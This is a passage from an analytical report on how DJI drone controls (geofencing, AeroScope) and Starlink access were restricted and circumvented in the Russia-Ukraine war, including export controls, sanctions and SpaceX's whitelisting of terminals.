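Critics pointed to a collision on 9 January 2025, four days before the American change, when a small DJI drone damaged an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles fires. The example helps both sides, because the blocks were still in place and had not prevented the collision, but a temporary zone reaches a drone only if the pilot's app has been online to download it. The critics have a better case against DJI's claim that Remote ID, an American rule that makes drones broadcast identifying information, now serves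 the same purpose as the blocks. Owners of drones under 250 grams can switch the broadcast off, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, and the drone in the collision was below that weight. An analyst in Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and contextualizing the DJI drones GEO system updates* also expected many older drones not to comply with the rule.

RNT Foundation's *DJI removes drone geofencing in U.S. endangering us all* (2025), from a group that campaigns for more resilient navigation systems, objected that the update removed a defence. Guards had been able to stop a drone by sending false satellite signals that made their site look like an airport, but the drone would now only warn its pilot. The group also noted that DJI had not made the change in Russia or China. The defence did work, but only on unmodified drones, and the Russian version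 disrupted shipping. On the Ukrainian front it probably mattered little by 2025, because the "1001" firmware already let a drone fly without satellite signals.

### AeroScope and the identification signal

From 2017 every DJI drone sold also broadcast its position, height, speed and serial number, and its pilot's position. DJI called the signal DroneID and sold a receiver for it, AeroScope, to police and security agencies. A portable version had a range of about 5 kilometres, and a fixed one could reach 50 in ideal conditions. If a drone strayed near a runway, police could use the signal to find its pilot.

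DJI says governments had made clear that they would impose such a system if manufacturers did not build one. In *A cool story, buried beneath bollocks*, the security writer the grugq (2022) objects to accounts that present AeroScope as a sinister Chinese tracking device, since DJI developed it for Western authorities. This is a fair correction about its purpose, but pilots in Ukraine were still in danger because they were broadcasting their positions and Russia had both AeroScope receivers and artillery.

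In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, publicly demanded that DJI block the products that were helping Russia. That month Hollister found no confirmed case of a strike on a pilot located by AeroScope. The later evidence is stronger, but it comes from Ukrainian soldiers and their trainers. According to C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022), an instructor said in August that casualties had been high at first. In October the spokesman for an air reconnaissance unit said that Russian forces could find its operators and begin targeting them within five or six minutes. The number of pilots killed this way is unknown.

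DJI could do little about receivers that Russia already had. The large fixed ones needed a digital certificate that was renewed yearly. DJI admitted that it could revoke a certificate early, but only on units connected to its cloud servers. The portable receivers needed no certificate. Ukraine also used AeroScope and wanted its own receivers to keep working. Several went offline after the invasion, and Ukrainians blamed DJI. The company denied any interference and helped restore some of them.

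DJI twice told journalists that the tracking signal was encrypted. On 31 March 2022 the security researcher Kevin Finisterre showed that it was not (DroneXL, 2022), and by 28 April DJI had admitted the error. Schiller and colleagues later decoded the signal with cheap standard equipment. Because the signal was unencrypted, restricting sales of the receiver had never limited who could read it.

The company also said that owners could not switch the signal off without losing control of the drone. Drone researchers had quietly shown in 2018 that this was false, according to C4ISRNET. In early May 2022, about ten weeks after the invasion, programmers released free software that disabled the signal. One officer heard about it from a friend in another drone unit, and other units used different programs that did the same thing. The news did not reach everyone at once, and in mid-May a Ukrainian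 operator was still hoping for American drones that AeroScope could not detect, according to DroneDJ's *Could Russian use of AeroScope drive Ukraine pilots from DJI drones* (2022).

DJI responded quickly. Sometime in June, Ukrainian troops began receiving drones whose firmware no longer allowed the signal to be switched off, and they had to hack each one to hide it. Some of DJI's changes also threatened to expose older drones whose owners had already disabled the signal. The Russians were still finding pilots with AeroScope in October. In early 2023 Schiller and colleagues published another way to disable the signal, and that summer the "1001" firmware hid Russian drones too. Mezha's *DJI has quietly discontinued the AeroScope drone detection system* (2023) reported that by March 2023 DJI had stopped making AeroScope receivers without announcing it. It was unclear then whether existing receivers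 would keep working.

How long it took to bypass DJI's tracking signal depends on where the count begins. Researchers needed about a year from the signal's introduction, and soldiers needed ten weeks from the start of the invasion. DJI's June 2022 fix lasted at most about a year, though exactly how long is uncertain. Troops who could hack their new drones may have bypassed it much sooner, and they had good reason to keep that secret.

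### The sales halt of April 2022

DJI announced on 26 April 2022 that it was suspending sales in both Russia and Ukraine, becoming the first Chinese company to pull out of Russia publicly after the invasion. Its spokesman Adam Lisberg said that DJI "abhors any use of our drones to cause harm" and that the halt would help to keep them out of combat. A month earlier the company had told Hollister that it would not withdraw from Russia. *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (Gordon, 2022) reported that in the meantime MediaMarkt, Europe's largest electronics retailer, had stopped selling DJI products, and Ukraine's accusations had begun to hurt sales in other countries. The halt gave retailers an answer to customers' complaints, whether or not it reduced the use of DJI drones in the war.

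DJI was badly placed to enforce a sales halt. It sells mostly to distributors, who sell to dealers, who sell to the public, and Lisberg said it knew far less about its customers than people assumed. An American dealer in AeroScope receivers told Hollister that DJI might know one of his customers was an American football stadium without knowing which. Fedorov had asked the company to block products bought in Russia, Syria and Lebanon, but DJI had no register, of the kind SpaceX later built for Starlink, to tell one side's drones from the other's.

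Russian buyers turned to the grey market. *Drone Policy in the U.S. and Ukraine*, a 2023 article in American Affairs, reports that resellers on Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, could still supply them, and that shipment records showed Chinese exporters sending DJI drones to Russia. Analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies checked trade records behind an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. Their account, *Russia's Quadcopter Express* (Stewart and Woods, 2023), describes quadcopters diverted to the war and withholds the names of some of the suppliers. Ukraine relied more on volunteers who bought drones abroad.

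The halt may have hurt Ukraine more than Russia. The American Affairs article reports that DJI limited shipments to resellers who supplied Ukraine, while Russians bought more easily. The article also argues for subsidising American drone makers against DJI, and that case is stronger if the company looks partial. Mezha (2025) mentions similar reports still circulating in early 2025 but gives no source. DJI's neutrality was in any case only formal, because losing the same supplier does more harm to the army with worse access to Chinese exporters.

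The Edgesource sensor counts allow a rough test of the halt, because recording began after it, in June 2022. Russian DJI drones were scarce in the first months and about as common as Ukrainian ones by early 2023, so Russia seems to have built most of its DJI fleet after the halt. The claimed totals for the "1001" firmware, which did not exist until more than a year after the halt, also suggest this. The first bypass of the halt cannot be dated, because existing stocks in both countries and private imports meant that supply never stopped.

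### China's export controls

In July 2023 the Chinese government announced its own restrictions on exports of drones and related equipment, effective from the start of September. The American Affairs article suggests that Beijing worried about appearing to back Russia, whose soldiers were visibly using Chinese products. These rules had an advantage over DJI's sales halt because customs officers can stop a parcel that a manufacturer cannot trace.

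The rules seem to have had only a modest effect on Russia's supply of quadcopters. If the "1001" group's figures are roughly right, Russian centres converted about 150,000 DJI drones between August 2024 and May 2025, a year or more after the rules came into force. Some of those drones may have been old stock or captured from Ukrainians, but not many could have been, because drones survive so few flights.

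On 19 October 2026 China revised the rules, effective 18 November. Exporters now need a licence for certain complete aircraft, some related technology, and autopilots and engines specially designed for drones, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026) reports that the controls also cover software. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the revision eased exports of products now common in civilian use. The revision could therefore slow the supply of parts for long-range drones and speed up the supply of ordinary quadcopters.

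Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's commissioner for sanctions policy, said the list covers engines for the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed (Vivdych, *Licensed, not banned*, 2026). BlackSeaNews' *Китай обмежив експорт компонентів для дронів, зокрема реактивних двигунів, автопілотів та радіомодулів* lists jet engines, autopilots and radio modules among the parts affected. Ukraine welcomed the change, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). The effect now depends on how China's Ministry of Commerce handles applications, and it has said it will approve those that meet the requirements. By early December the rules had been in force for less than three weeks, too short for any shortage to show in the number of Gerans Russia launches.

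### Western sanctions and the 705 components

Western governments restricted technology exports to Russia in 2014 and much more severely in 2022. Bondar reports in the CSIS study of Russian drones that direct Western exports of chips and microelectronics then fell sharply, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. China became the main route, and by 2024 India, which has not joined the sanctions, had become the second-largest supplier of restricted technology.

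Bondar also counted the parts by where their makers are based, using a database of foreign components recovered from Russian weapons that Ukrainian military intelligence publishes. The database held more than 5,350 entries in January 2026. Bondar narrowed these to 705 drone components that could support onboard AI, namely processors to run the software, memory to store it and sensors to supply it with data.

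| Component | Number | Share from US firms | Other large suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | Just under 57% | Switzerland over 20%, Netherlands about 8% |
| Memory and storage | 122 | About 69% | Not broken down |
| Sensors | 118 | About 38% | China about 16%, Japan just over 15%, Netherlands under 14% |
| All | 705 | More than 50% | China under 9% |

These figures classify parts by where the manufacturer has its headquarters, so an American-designed chip that a Hong Kong trader sold to Russia counts as American. China's share of under 9 per cent is therefore compatible with its role as the main route by which these parts reach Russia. The count also leaves out motors, batteries and airframes. The V2U, a Russian attack drone that Bondar examines, has an Nvidia computing module but Chinese motors and batteries. Bondar counted every processor that could in theory run AI, and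 acknowledges that finding one in a drone does not prove the drone was autonomous.

The sample covers only drones that Ukrainians recovered and examined, and Ukraine's government benefits from showing Western components in Russian weapons because it wants tighter sanctions. The percentages of components also do not show how many units Russia obtained or whether it bought them before 2022. The count is good evidence that Russian drones depend on parts from companies in countries that have sanctioned Russia, but weaker evidence of how many such parts still reach Russia. Bondar, however, takes the Nvidia module in the V2U as a sign that Russia can still obtain powerful hardware.

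### Effects on price and domestic production

The count doesn't show what Russia paid. The clearest price comparison comes from outside the war. After Congress restricted the US military's purchases of Chinese drones in 2019, the Pentagon approved a list of alternatives. The Department of the Interior, which needed drones for surveys and firefighting, complained that these cost eight to fourteen times as much as Chinese equivalents. That gives a rough idea of how much more an army would pay to do without Chinese suppliers, and helps explain why neither side has done so.

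Output is easier to track than price. Russia's launches of Shahed-type drones reached a record in June 2025, more than three years into the sanctions. The sanctions did not cap production, although it might have grown faster without them. A draft Russian strategy suggests that Russia still depends on foreign drones and parts. It aims for Russian companies to meet at least 75 per cent of the country's demand for drones by 2030, and to replace foreign engines, electronics and navigation modules with domestic ones. About 220 organisations already make components, and the plan calls for roughly 200 more.

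Ukraine also began making its own drones, partly because DJI had become an unreliable supplier. In 2023 the government planned to spend more than $550 million on drone technology, and hundreds of small workshops were already building drones. The American Affairs article attributes this growth to the army's enormous need for drones, DJI's restrictions and Russian jamming of DJI models. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, and the army's need alone might have been enough to produce the growth.

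### Software on the drone and goods that have to cross a border

DJI's no-fly zones and its identification signal both ran on a machine that the user held. Once someone had found a way around them, other owners could easily use it, and DJI's repairs reached only new drones and owners who accepted an update. How long each control lasted seems to have depended more on users' motives than on the quality of the software. Researchers knew in 2018 that the signal could be silenced, but troops had no easy tool for doing so until the spring of 2022, when Russian artillery gave them an urgent reason to want one. Before that, most owners did not object to the limits. The zones did keep careless people away from airports, and their record in Ukraine does not show how well they served that purpose.

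People a device's maker never had in mind can also exploit the controls built into it. Russian bodyguards used DJI's no-fly zones to protect Putin, and Russian gunners used its safety signal to find Ukrainian pilots. DJI could do little to stop either, because neither use depended on its servers.

Supply controls on drones can still have an effect after buyers first get around them, because a drone cannot be copied like a program. An army that loses thousands of drones a month has to keep buying, and each purchase is another chance for a customs officer to block it or for a reseller to raise the price. But a partial control also gives the buyer time to find other routes and build factories. On the evidence so far, DJI's sales halt and Western sanctions only made Russia's purchases less convenient. China's rules on Geran engines are a more promising test, because an engine designed for a drone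 has few civilian buyers, whereas a general-purpose chip may pass through several traders before anyone asks what it is for.

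## Starlink: shutting out Russian terminals

DJI had little control over who flew its drones after it sold them. SpaceX kept far more control over Starlink, because a terminal doesn't work without the company's satellites. Even so, Russian units used Starlink in occupied Ukraine for about two years before SpaceX shut most of them out in February 2026.

### What SpaceX can check

A Starlink terminal switches to a new satellite every few minutes as the satellites pass over. The current satellite relays the terminal's traffic to a ground station, sometimes through other satellites. Each terminal has a built-in identity, and the network carries data only for recognised terminals on active accounts. The network also needs each terminal's location, because the satellites aim their beams at specific areas on the ground.

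SpaceX can therefore refuse service to a single device, an account or every terminal in an area. It can also calculate a terminal's speed from its changing position and cut off service above a set limit. None of these methods shows SpaceX which army is using a terminal.

### Why a geofence could not follow the front

SpaceX does not offer Starlink in Russia, so a terminal loses its connection after crossing the border, as Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) explains. That geofence is easy to draw because the border is fixed. A geofence around occupied Ukraine would have had to follow a moving front, where small groups from both armies are often intermingled and a terminal could belong to either side. A Ukrainian unit that advanced past it could also lose its connection mid-attack, as reportedly happened when Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024.

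Accounts did not reliably show which terminals were Russian either. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) estimates that Ukraine had around 200,000 terminals by autumn 2025, only half of which had come through official channels. Soldiers and volunteers had bought many of the army's terminals with their own money. An undeclared terminal was therefore more likely to be Ukrainian than Russian, which is probably why Kyiv and SpaceX took no decisive action for so long.

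In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that cutting off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukrainian drone operations. He also said that month that Ukraine had found an algorithm for excluding Russian terminals and had proposed it to SpaceX. The Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva interprets this as the registration of all terminals, which Ukraine introduced almost two years later.

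### How Russian units got their terminals

By 2023, frontline Russian troops had Starlink terminals that had been smuggled in through Central Asia and the Persian Gulf. Savage's *Ukraine conflict* reports that on 11 February 2024 Ukrainian military intelligence said Russian use was becoming "systemic". The agency named the 83rd Air Assault Brigade, then fighting in Donetsk region, among the users. A few weeks earlier, the Kremlin's spokesman had said that nobody in Russia could use Starlink officially because it was not certified there.

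Importers were filing paperwork for Starlink terminals. The investigative outlet Nordsint searched the declarations that companies submit to show that a product meets Russian technical rules. Nordsint's *A mistake in the declarations* (2026) describes one Starlink filing that gave the address of a Tesla dealership in Amsterdam as the manufacturer's. Another, from May 2024, named a freight company in the United Arab Emirates. Eight days later, a Telegram channel that advertises terminals for military use published photographs of boxes with that company's stickers. The company told Nordsint that it had only carried the goods from Dubai to Kyrgyzstan, for tourist facilities near a lake. The waybill listed the cargo as routers but gave the customs code for car parts, which the company called a clerical error.

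By 2025 Russians could buy Starlink terminals on Wildberries and Ozon, two large Russian online marketplaces. The terminals ran on accounts registered in third countries, often in Europe. SpaceX's statement that it did not sell to Russia, directly or indirectly, may have been accurate, but it showed little about who was using the service.

Russian units used the terminals mainly to send live drone video to their headquarters, usually over Discord, a chat service for gamers that Russia had blocked. Officers watched the video and directed individual soldiers by radio or Telegram message. The Insider's *No connection* reports that troops tried to place terminals as near the front as possible and mounted some on horses.

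### Terminals on attack drones

Russian crews had earlier tried to guide long-range drones through Ukraine's mobile phone network, using Ukrainian SIM cards. Ukraine responded by detecting and disabling cards that moved at high speed. Starlink gave the crews a faster connection that was much harder to jam.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, traces the change in *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). In early November 2025 Rubikon, the Russian defence ministry's specialist drone unit, reportedly began flying the Molniya with a terminal on board. Crews could then strike vehicles on the highway between Pokrovsk and Pavlohrad, one of Ukraine's main supply routes, up to 100 kilometres behind the front. The basic model's range was much shorter. On 15 January 2026 Ukrainians first saw a terminal on the BM-35, a faster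 attack drone that could then fly up to 500 kilometres. Russian developers also began adding explosives to destroy the terminal if the drone came down, which would leave Ukraine with fewer terminals to examine.

A Russian blogger claimed that BM-35 drones spent more than four hours over Kyiv on 26 January. Khimich (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, calls this the turning point, but The Insider points to a strike the next day on a passenger train in Kharkiv region, which killed six people and gave Ukraine its formal reason to act. It is uncertain whether Starlink guided that attack. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, thought the drones had more likely used a mesh network, in which each drone passes the signal on to others. He said a mesh network was also used in the 1 February strike on a miners' bus, which killed at least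 12 people. So Russian pilots already had another way to chase moving targets, but it required many drones in the air at once.

### The speed limit, the list and the disconnection

SpaceX's first measure, in force by 31 January, cut off terminals in Ukraine that moved faster than about 90 kilometres an hour. Meduza reports that a terminal restarted itself after two minutes above that speed, although other accounts put the threshold as low as 70. According to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*, the limit was just below the cruising speed of the strike drones that Russia was fitting with terminals. The restart suggests that part of this control ran on the terminal, as DJI's no-fly zones ran on the drone. But a pilot who disabled that part would still have needed SpaceX to carry the signal.

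On 1 February Elon Musk posted that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to "have worked", according to TechSpot. The speed limit was then the only step in force. It did not affect stationary terminals, such as those in trenches, and by one Russian blogger's account many reconnaissance drones flew at only 40 to 60 kilometres an hour. The limit also applied to Ukrainian drones, except those with access to Starshield, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). The Insider reports that only a few thousand terminals have Starshield access.

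Ukraine's government approved the whitelist on 2 February, The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine implementing Starlink registration to counter Russian use of US-produced terminals* reports. Owners had to submit the kit number on the box, the terminal's identifier and the Starlink account number, if they had them, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones*. Military units entered the details in DELTA, the army's battlefield management system. Businesses could apply on the state services portal from 3 February. Private owners could register one terminal online but had to go to a government service centre if they had several, to prevent collaborators from registering terminals in bulk remotely. Ukraine compiles the list, and SpaceX blocks terminals that are not on it.

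The first version covered terminals that owners had submitted by the end of 3 February, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *How to complete Starlink verification*. On 4 February Russian bloggers reported that frontline troops had lost their connections. The next day Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced that the first registered terminals were working and the Russian ones were blocked.

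The cut-off happened in steps, and accounts that give a single date often refer to different ones. The Institute for the Study of War says in its summary that SpaceX blocked Russian users on 1 February, but its chronology links that date to the restriction on drones. Khimich gives 2 February, when the whitelist rules took effect. Most Russian users seem to have lost service on 4 February, so this is the date to use when judging the cut-off's effect on the Russian army.

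### What registration cost Ukrainians

Some Ukrainian army terminals stopped working along with the Russian ones because nobody had registered them yet. Some soldiers complained that newly registered terminals would not reconnect. SpaceX received an updated list only once a day, so units could have to wait even after a successful application. Beskrestnov said that Ukrainian units had trouble only where they had not registered in time, but a unit that relied on its terminal to see the enemy lost that view while it was disconnected.

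Many terminals at the front belonged to soldiers or volunteers, some of whom feared that the state would seize any equipment they registered, despite assurances that it would not. Civilians queued from early morning at service centres, most of which were on backup power after Russian strikes on the electricity grid. It is unknown how many Ukrainian units lost their connection, or for how long.

The burden did not end in February, because every new terminal has to go through the same process. In October 2026 the head of a company that helps supply Starlink equipment said that tens of thousands of terminals were arriving in Ukraine each month, according to Kuragina.

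### Effects on the Russian army

On 5 February, Beskrestnov announced a "catastrophe" for Russia, saying that command had completely collapsed and assaults had stopped in many areas (The Washington Times, 2026). A source in Ukraine's General Staff was more cautious and spoke of fewer attacks in some sectors (bne IntelliNews, *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*, 2026). Pro-war Russian bloggers agreed the damage was serious, and one wrote that control over parts of the front had gone back to its 2022 level. Because these bloggers support the war, their complaints are better evidence than Kyiv's claims. Russia's defence ministry said the loss had not affected its drone troops, and its head of communications claimed that individual units had used Starlink mainly to mislead the enemy.

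The most often quoted assault figures are weak evidence that losing Starlink reduced Russian attacks. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February. The average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was exceptional and the following week was roughly normal. The fall also began on 2 February, two days before most Russian units seem to have lost their connections.

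Ukraine did gain ground that month. One calculation, based on data from the Institute for the Study of War, puts the land retaken in less than a week at more than 200 square kilometres, while a more conservative one puts it at 49. *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (Kitachayev, 2026) cites Ukrainian media reports of up to 300 and notes that DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, marked the recaptured land as contested. In the last two weeks of February, Ukraine took more territory than it lost for the first time since 2023.

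NATO officials attributed these gains directly to the cut-off. The Insider suggests that several causes may have combined, including Ukraine's transfer of large forces to the area. Another possible cause is the decision by Russia's internet censor on 10 February to slow down Telegram, which Russian troops used to share coordinates and drone video. The authorities later agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected the two losses to bring "inconvenience and inefficiency" but no collapse of command. Post (2026), in *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*, argues that Russia's small, dispersed assault groups need Starlink less than Ukrainian forces do. The cut-off probably helped Ukraine's advance by slowing Russian reactions, but there is no good way to estimate how many square kilometres Ukraine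 gained because of it.

Its effect on drones is much clearer. At the start of February, Rubikon stopped posting videos of strikes deep in the Ukrainian rear. It still published other strikes, but without detailed locations. Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that Molniyas had stopped attacking supply routes in Dnipropetrovsk region. Neither observation would prove much alone, since Rubikon chooses what to publish, but together they are consistent with a drone unit losing its long-range link. Russia still had other weapons for some of the same targets. A Ukrainian military spokesman in the south reported fewer FPV strikes and more glide bombs after the cut-off.

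### Terminals in other people's names

The whitelist could not verify that the person who registered a terminal was the one using it. Within weeks, Russian handlers were paying Ukrainians to register terminals for them. In February Ukraine's security service, the SSU, detained a couple in Odesa region who had allegedly agreed to do so for $30 a terminal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026). Ukrainian officials said that Russians were also blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals. One Russian channel about drones claimed to know of 200 successful registrations through paid helpers.

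Russian units were so desperate to reconnect their terminals that they were easy to deceive. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian troops in Ukraine tricked into revealing battlefield locations* (2026) describes how Ukraine's 256th Cyber Assault Division promoted a fake registration service on Telegram. The group said it had collected the locations of almost 2,500 Russian terminals, nearly $6,000 in fees and the names of 31 Ukrainians willing to register terminals for Russia. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation. If the terminal count is right, Russian units had at least that many to reconnect.

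In April the independent outlet Verstka found Telegram sellers offering terminals that Ukrainians had registered and then sent to Russia through third countries. The terminals cost more than 100,000 roubles each, according to UNN's *Russian troops are increasingly bypassing Starlink blocking through accounts of Ukrainian citizens*. A Russian soldier told Verstka that only "a few" of the terminals his side had bought worked, as Militarnyi's *Active Starlink Terminals Reach the Russian Military Despite Blocking* reports. Russian troops also used captured Ukrainian equipment.

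The table lists accusations that the SSU has announced. Euromaidan Press noted in August that none of the three suspects in that month's first case had been convicted. The Izium case comes from The Kyiv Independent's *SBU detains alleged Russian agent accused of registering 27 Starlink terminals* (2026), and the October case from 24 Канал's *Намеревался активировать 148 терминалов*.

| Announced in 2026 | Place | Terminals | Alleged scheme |
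|---|---|---|---|
| February | Odesa region | Not stated | A couple registering for $30 each |
| Late June | Not stated | Not stated | Eight suspects registering in their own names and recruiting others |
| 24 July | Kyiv | 76 | Fake passports and an unwitting postal worker |
| 25 July | Dnipro | More than 1,000 | Other people's identities, used at post offices |
| 10 August | Dnipro and Zhytomyr | Not stated | Two groups that recruited acquaintances for money |
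| 18 August | Izium | 27 | One suspect, registering for assault units and drone crews |
| 14 October | Not stated | 148 attempted | An 18-year-old accused of working for the FSB, Russia's security service |

The Dnipro case is by far the largest, and it came to light soon after reports that the cut-off had worked. On 3 July RBC-Ukraine's *Росіяни хитрі. У ДШВ розповіли, чи використовує ворог Starlink на фронті* reported only isolated cases of Russians still using Starlink at the front. On 15 July Fedorov, by then out of office, listed the cut-off as his top achievement, according to NV. Ten days later the SSU announced that one man had got more than 1,000 terminals onto the list. These accounts are consistent if many of those terminals had not yet reached the front, or had stopped working there. The SSU says it blocked all of them, but it has not said how long they had worked.

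SpaceX can also look for registered terminals operating on the Russian side of the front. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak doubted in March that paid registrations would help Russia much, because the system would show where the terminals were. This check should work well far behind Russian lines, but near the front it has the same problem that made geofencing fail, because a registered terminal in contested ground may belong to a Ukrainian assault team.

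Khimich concludes that a mass-market civilian service cannot reliably keep an army out, so governments must either restrict civilian sales or accept the abuse. He is right that the whitelist lets some Russian terminals through, but a false registration does much less damage than the "1001" firmware did to DJI's controls. It restores service to only one terminal, and SpaceX can cancel it remotely once somebody notices, much as the host of an AI model can close an account.

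### Russian substitutes

The obvious replacement was satellite internet from Gazprom, Russia's state gas company. Its satellites orbit much higher than Starlink's, which delays the signal, and they need a large dish that soldiers must aim precisely. Euromaidan Press' *It's ass* (2026) reports complaints published by Ukrainian military intelligence, which says it intercepted them. Users said that wind or snow could shift the dish and break the connection, and that setup required a code available only online. The dishes were also easy to spot, and Ukrainians used them to locate company and battalion command posts.

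Other units laid fibre-optic cable, went back to field telephones or linked their positions with Wi-Fi relays, but Ukrainian drones then targeted the relays' antennas. Some pilots radioed what they saw, and a Ukrainian officer in the Lyman sector told Post that he could listen in. Starlink had brought live video to small units in the trenches, but with the substitutes only the higher levels of command had full internet access.

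Stupak expected Russia to need about three months, possibly longer, to produce a solution at scale. The commander of a Ukrainian drone brigade said six months. Russia's long-term answer was Rassvet ("dawn"), its own network of low-orbit satellites. In February the government said it had built 16 of the satellites, and a Russian blogger pointed out that a working service would need far more.

On 6 November 2026, nine months after the cut-off, Flynn (2026) reported in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* that Russia was already using Rassvet for military communications, according to Ukrainian military intelligence. Kyiv has an interest in stressing the threat, because it is pressing its allies to act against the 49 Russian and Belarusian firms that it says are building the network. According to Katola (2026), in *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company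 can switch off*, the allies had sanctioned only 26 of them. Rassvet does not seem to have replaced Starlink yet, since Russia was allegedly still trying to get 148 more terminals onto Ukraine's list three weeks before Flynn's report.

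## Starlink: limits on Ukraine's own use and who orders them

Ukrainian forces use the same Starlink network that SpaceX shut Russian terminals out of, and they have lost connections they were counting on, first in 2022 and most recently in the autumn of 2026. The troops noticed at once, but even the US Congress has struggled to learn who made the decisions behind these losses.

### Crimea and Kherson, 2022

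In September 2022 Ukraine sent remote-controlled boats packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats relied on Starlink, lost their connection near the coast and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, published a year later, at first said that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage there. Musk replied that coverage around Crimea had never been on and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it, and Isaacson accepted the correction.

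Musk said he refused because helping to sink the fleet would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and because US sanctions barred the company from serving Crimea without government approval. He added that he would have obeyed an order from the president but received none. By his account, then, the refusal was partly his own judgement and partly the US government's.

In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious case. Three people familiar with the order said that in late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced in the south, Musk told a SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. At least 100 terminals lost service. A Ukrainian military official said that drones monitoring Russian forces lost their connections, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not specify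 any errors.

The Financial Times reported in October 2022 that Ukrainian troops were losing Starlink as they entered liberated territory, but a geofence that lagged behind the front would also have caused this, so the outages alone would not prove that Musk gave such an order. Reuters' sources described the order itself, but they were anonymous, and no company records have emerged to confirm or refute their account. Senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) cited the Reuters report in a letter to Musk on 13 November 2026, but they asked SpaceX to preserve only records created since 1 September 2026.

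### Starshield

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told a conference in Washington that the company had never intended Starlink to be weaponised. She said Ukraine could use it for communications, but using it to control drones went beyond any agreement, and SpaceX had taken steps to limit this, which she did not describe. Starlink's terms of service also state that it is not meant for offensive or defensive weapons, which covers drones that shoot down incoming bombs as well as drones that attack supply trucks.

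Starshield, which SpaceX had announced in December 2022, was supposed to relieve the company of such decisions. In September 2023 Musk wrote that Starlink needed to remain a civilian network, and that the US government would own Starshield and the Space Force would control it.

The name Starshield covers two things. The Pentagon has bought dedicated Starshield satellites, including some for missile warning. Ukraine uses a service that the US government buys under contract and that runs over the commercial Starlink satellites, as James Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, pointed out in a letter to Musk. SpaceX still operates the network that serves Ukraine, though Musk's description may fit the dedicated satellites.

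February's speed limit did not apply to Starshield, so it was the obvious choice for Ukraine's faster aircraft, including the small interceptor drones that ram incoming attack drones. The exemption ended in October.

### The speed cap of October 2026

The cap came during a quarrel between Kyiv and Washington. President Donald Trump wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries and blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the November midterm elections. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, his envoys told Ukrainian officials they were frustrated at having to ask repeatedly. They also defended a deal for Russia to supply diesel to the United States and other markets. This account comes from *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

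During the night of 13 October, moving Ukrainian Starlink terminals began losing their connection. A defence ministry official said nobody had warned the armed forces. *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* (Stanciuc, 2026) says early reports put the cut-off between 72 and 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the vehicle and the unit. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Serhiy Beskrestnov, the defence ministry's radio adviser, gave a single figure of 100 miles an hour, or about 160 kilometres an hour. On 15 October a person in the ministry told Reuters that terminals were working in motion again, but only up to that speed. SpaceX may have loosened a stricter limit after the first day, or the lower early figures may have had other causes.

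Zelensky said that Ukraine had tested Starshield-equipped vehicles elsewhere in Europe and that the connection held at speed. If so, a fault in the terminals cannot explain the failures. The test suggests that the cause was a setting that applied to Ukraine, but it does not show who chose that setting.

Some units cancelled missions. Slower drones were harder to launch and easier for Russian air defences to hit. One strike commander said the cap had stopped his unit's flights with the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, and compared the effect to a nuclear strike. His crews used a mesh network to hit targets beyond Russian jamming, but all the drones in it depended on one aircraft with a Starlink terminal.

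Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, was calmer, saying the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had hurt civilians more (Cook 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). The two commanders were probably describing different kinds of fighting. A speed cap would barely affect a corps of ground troops, who mostly use Starlink for communications, but it could stop a unit from flying fast drones by satellite.

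The danger to civilians came from Russia's jet-powered attack drones, which fly at about 400 kilometres an hour. An interceptor limited to 161 kilometres an hour cannot chase one and can at best meet it head-on. According to the senators' letter, Russia carried out nearly 4,000 aerial attacks between 13 and 24 October. It is unknown how many of them a faster interceptor would have stopped.

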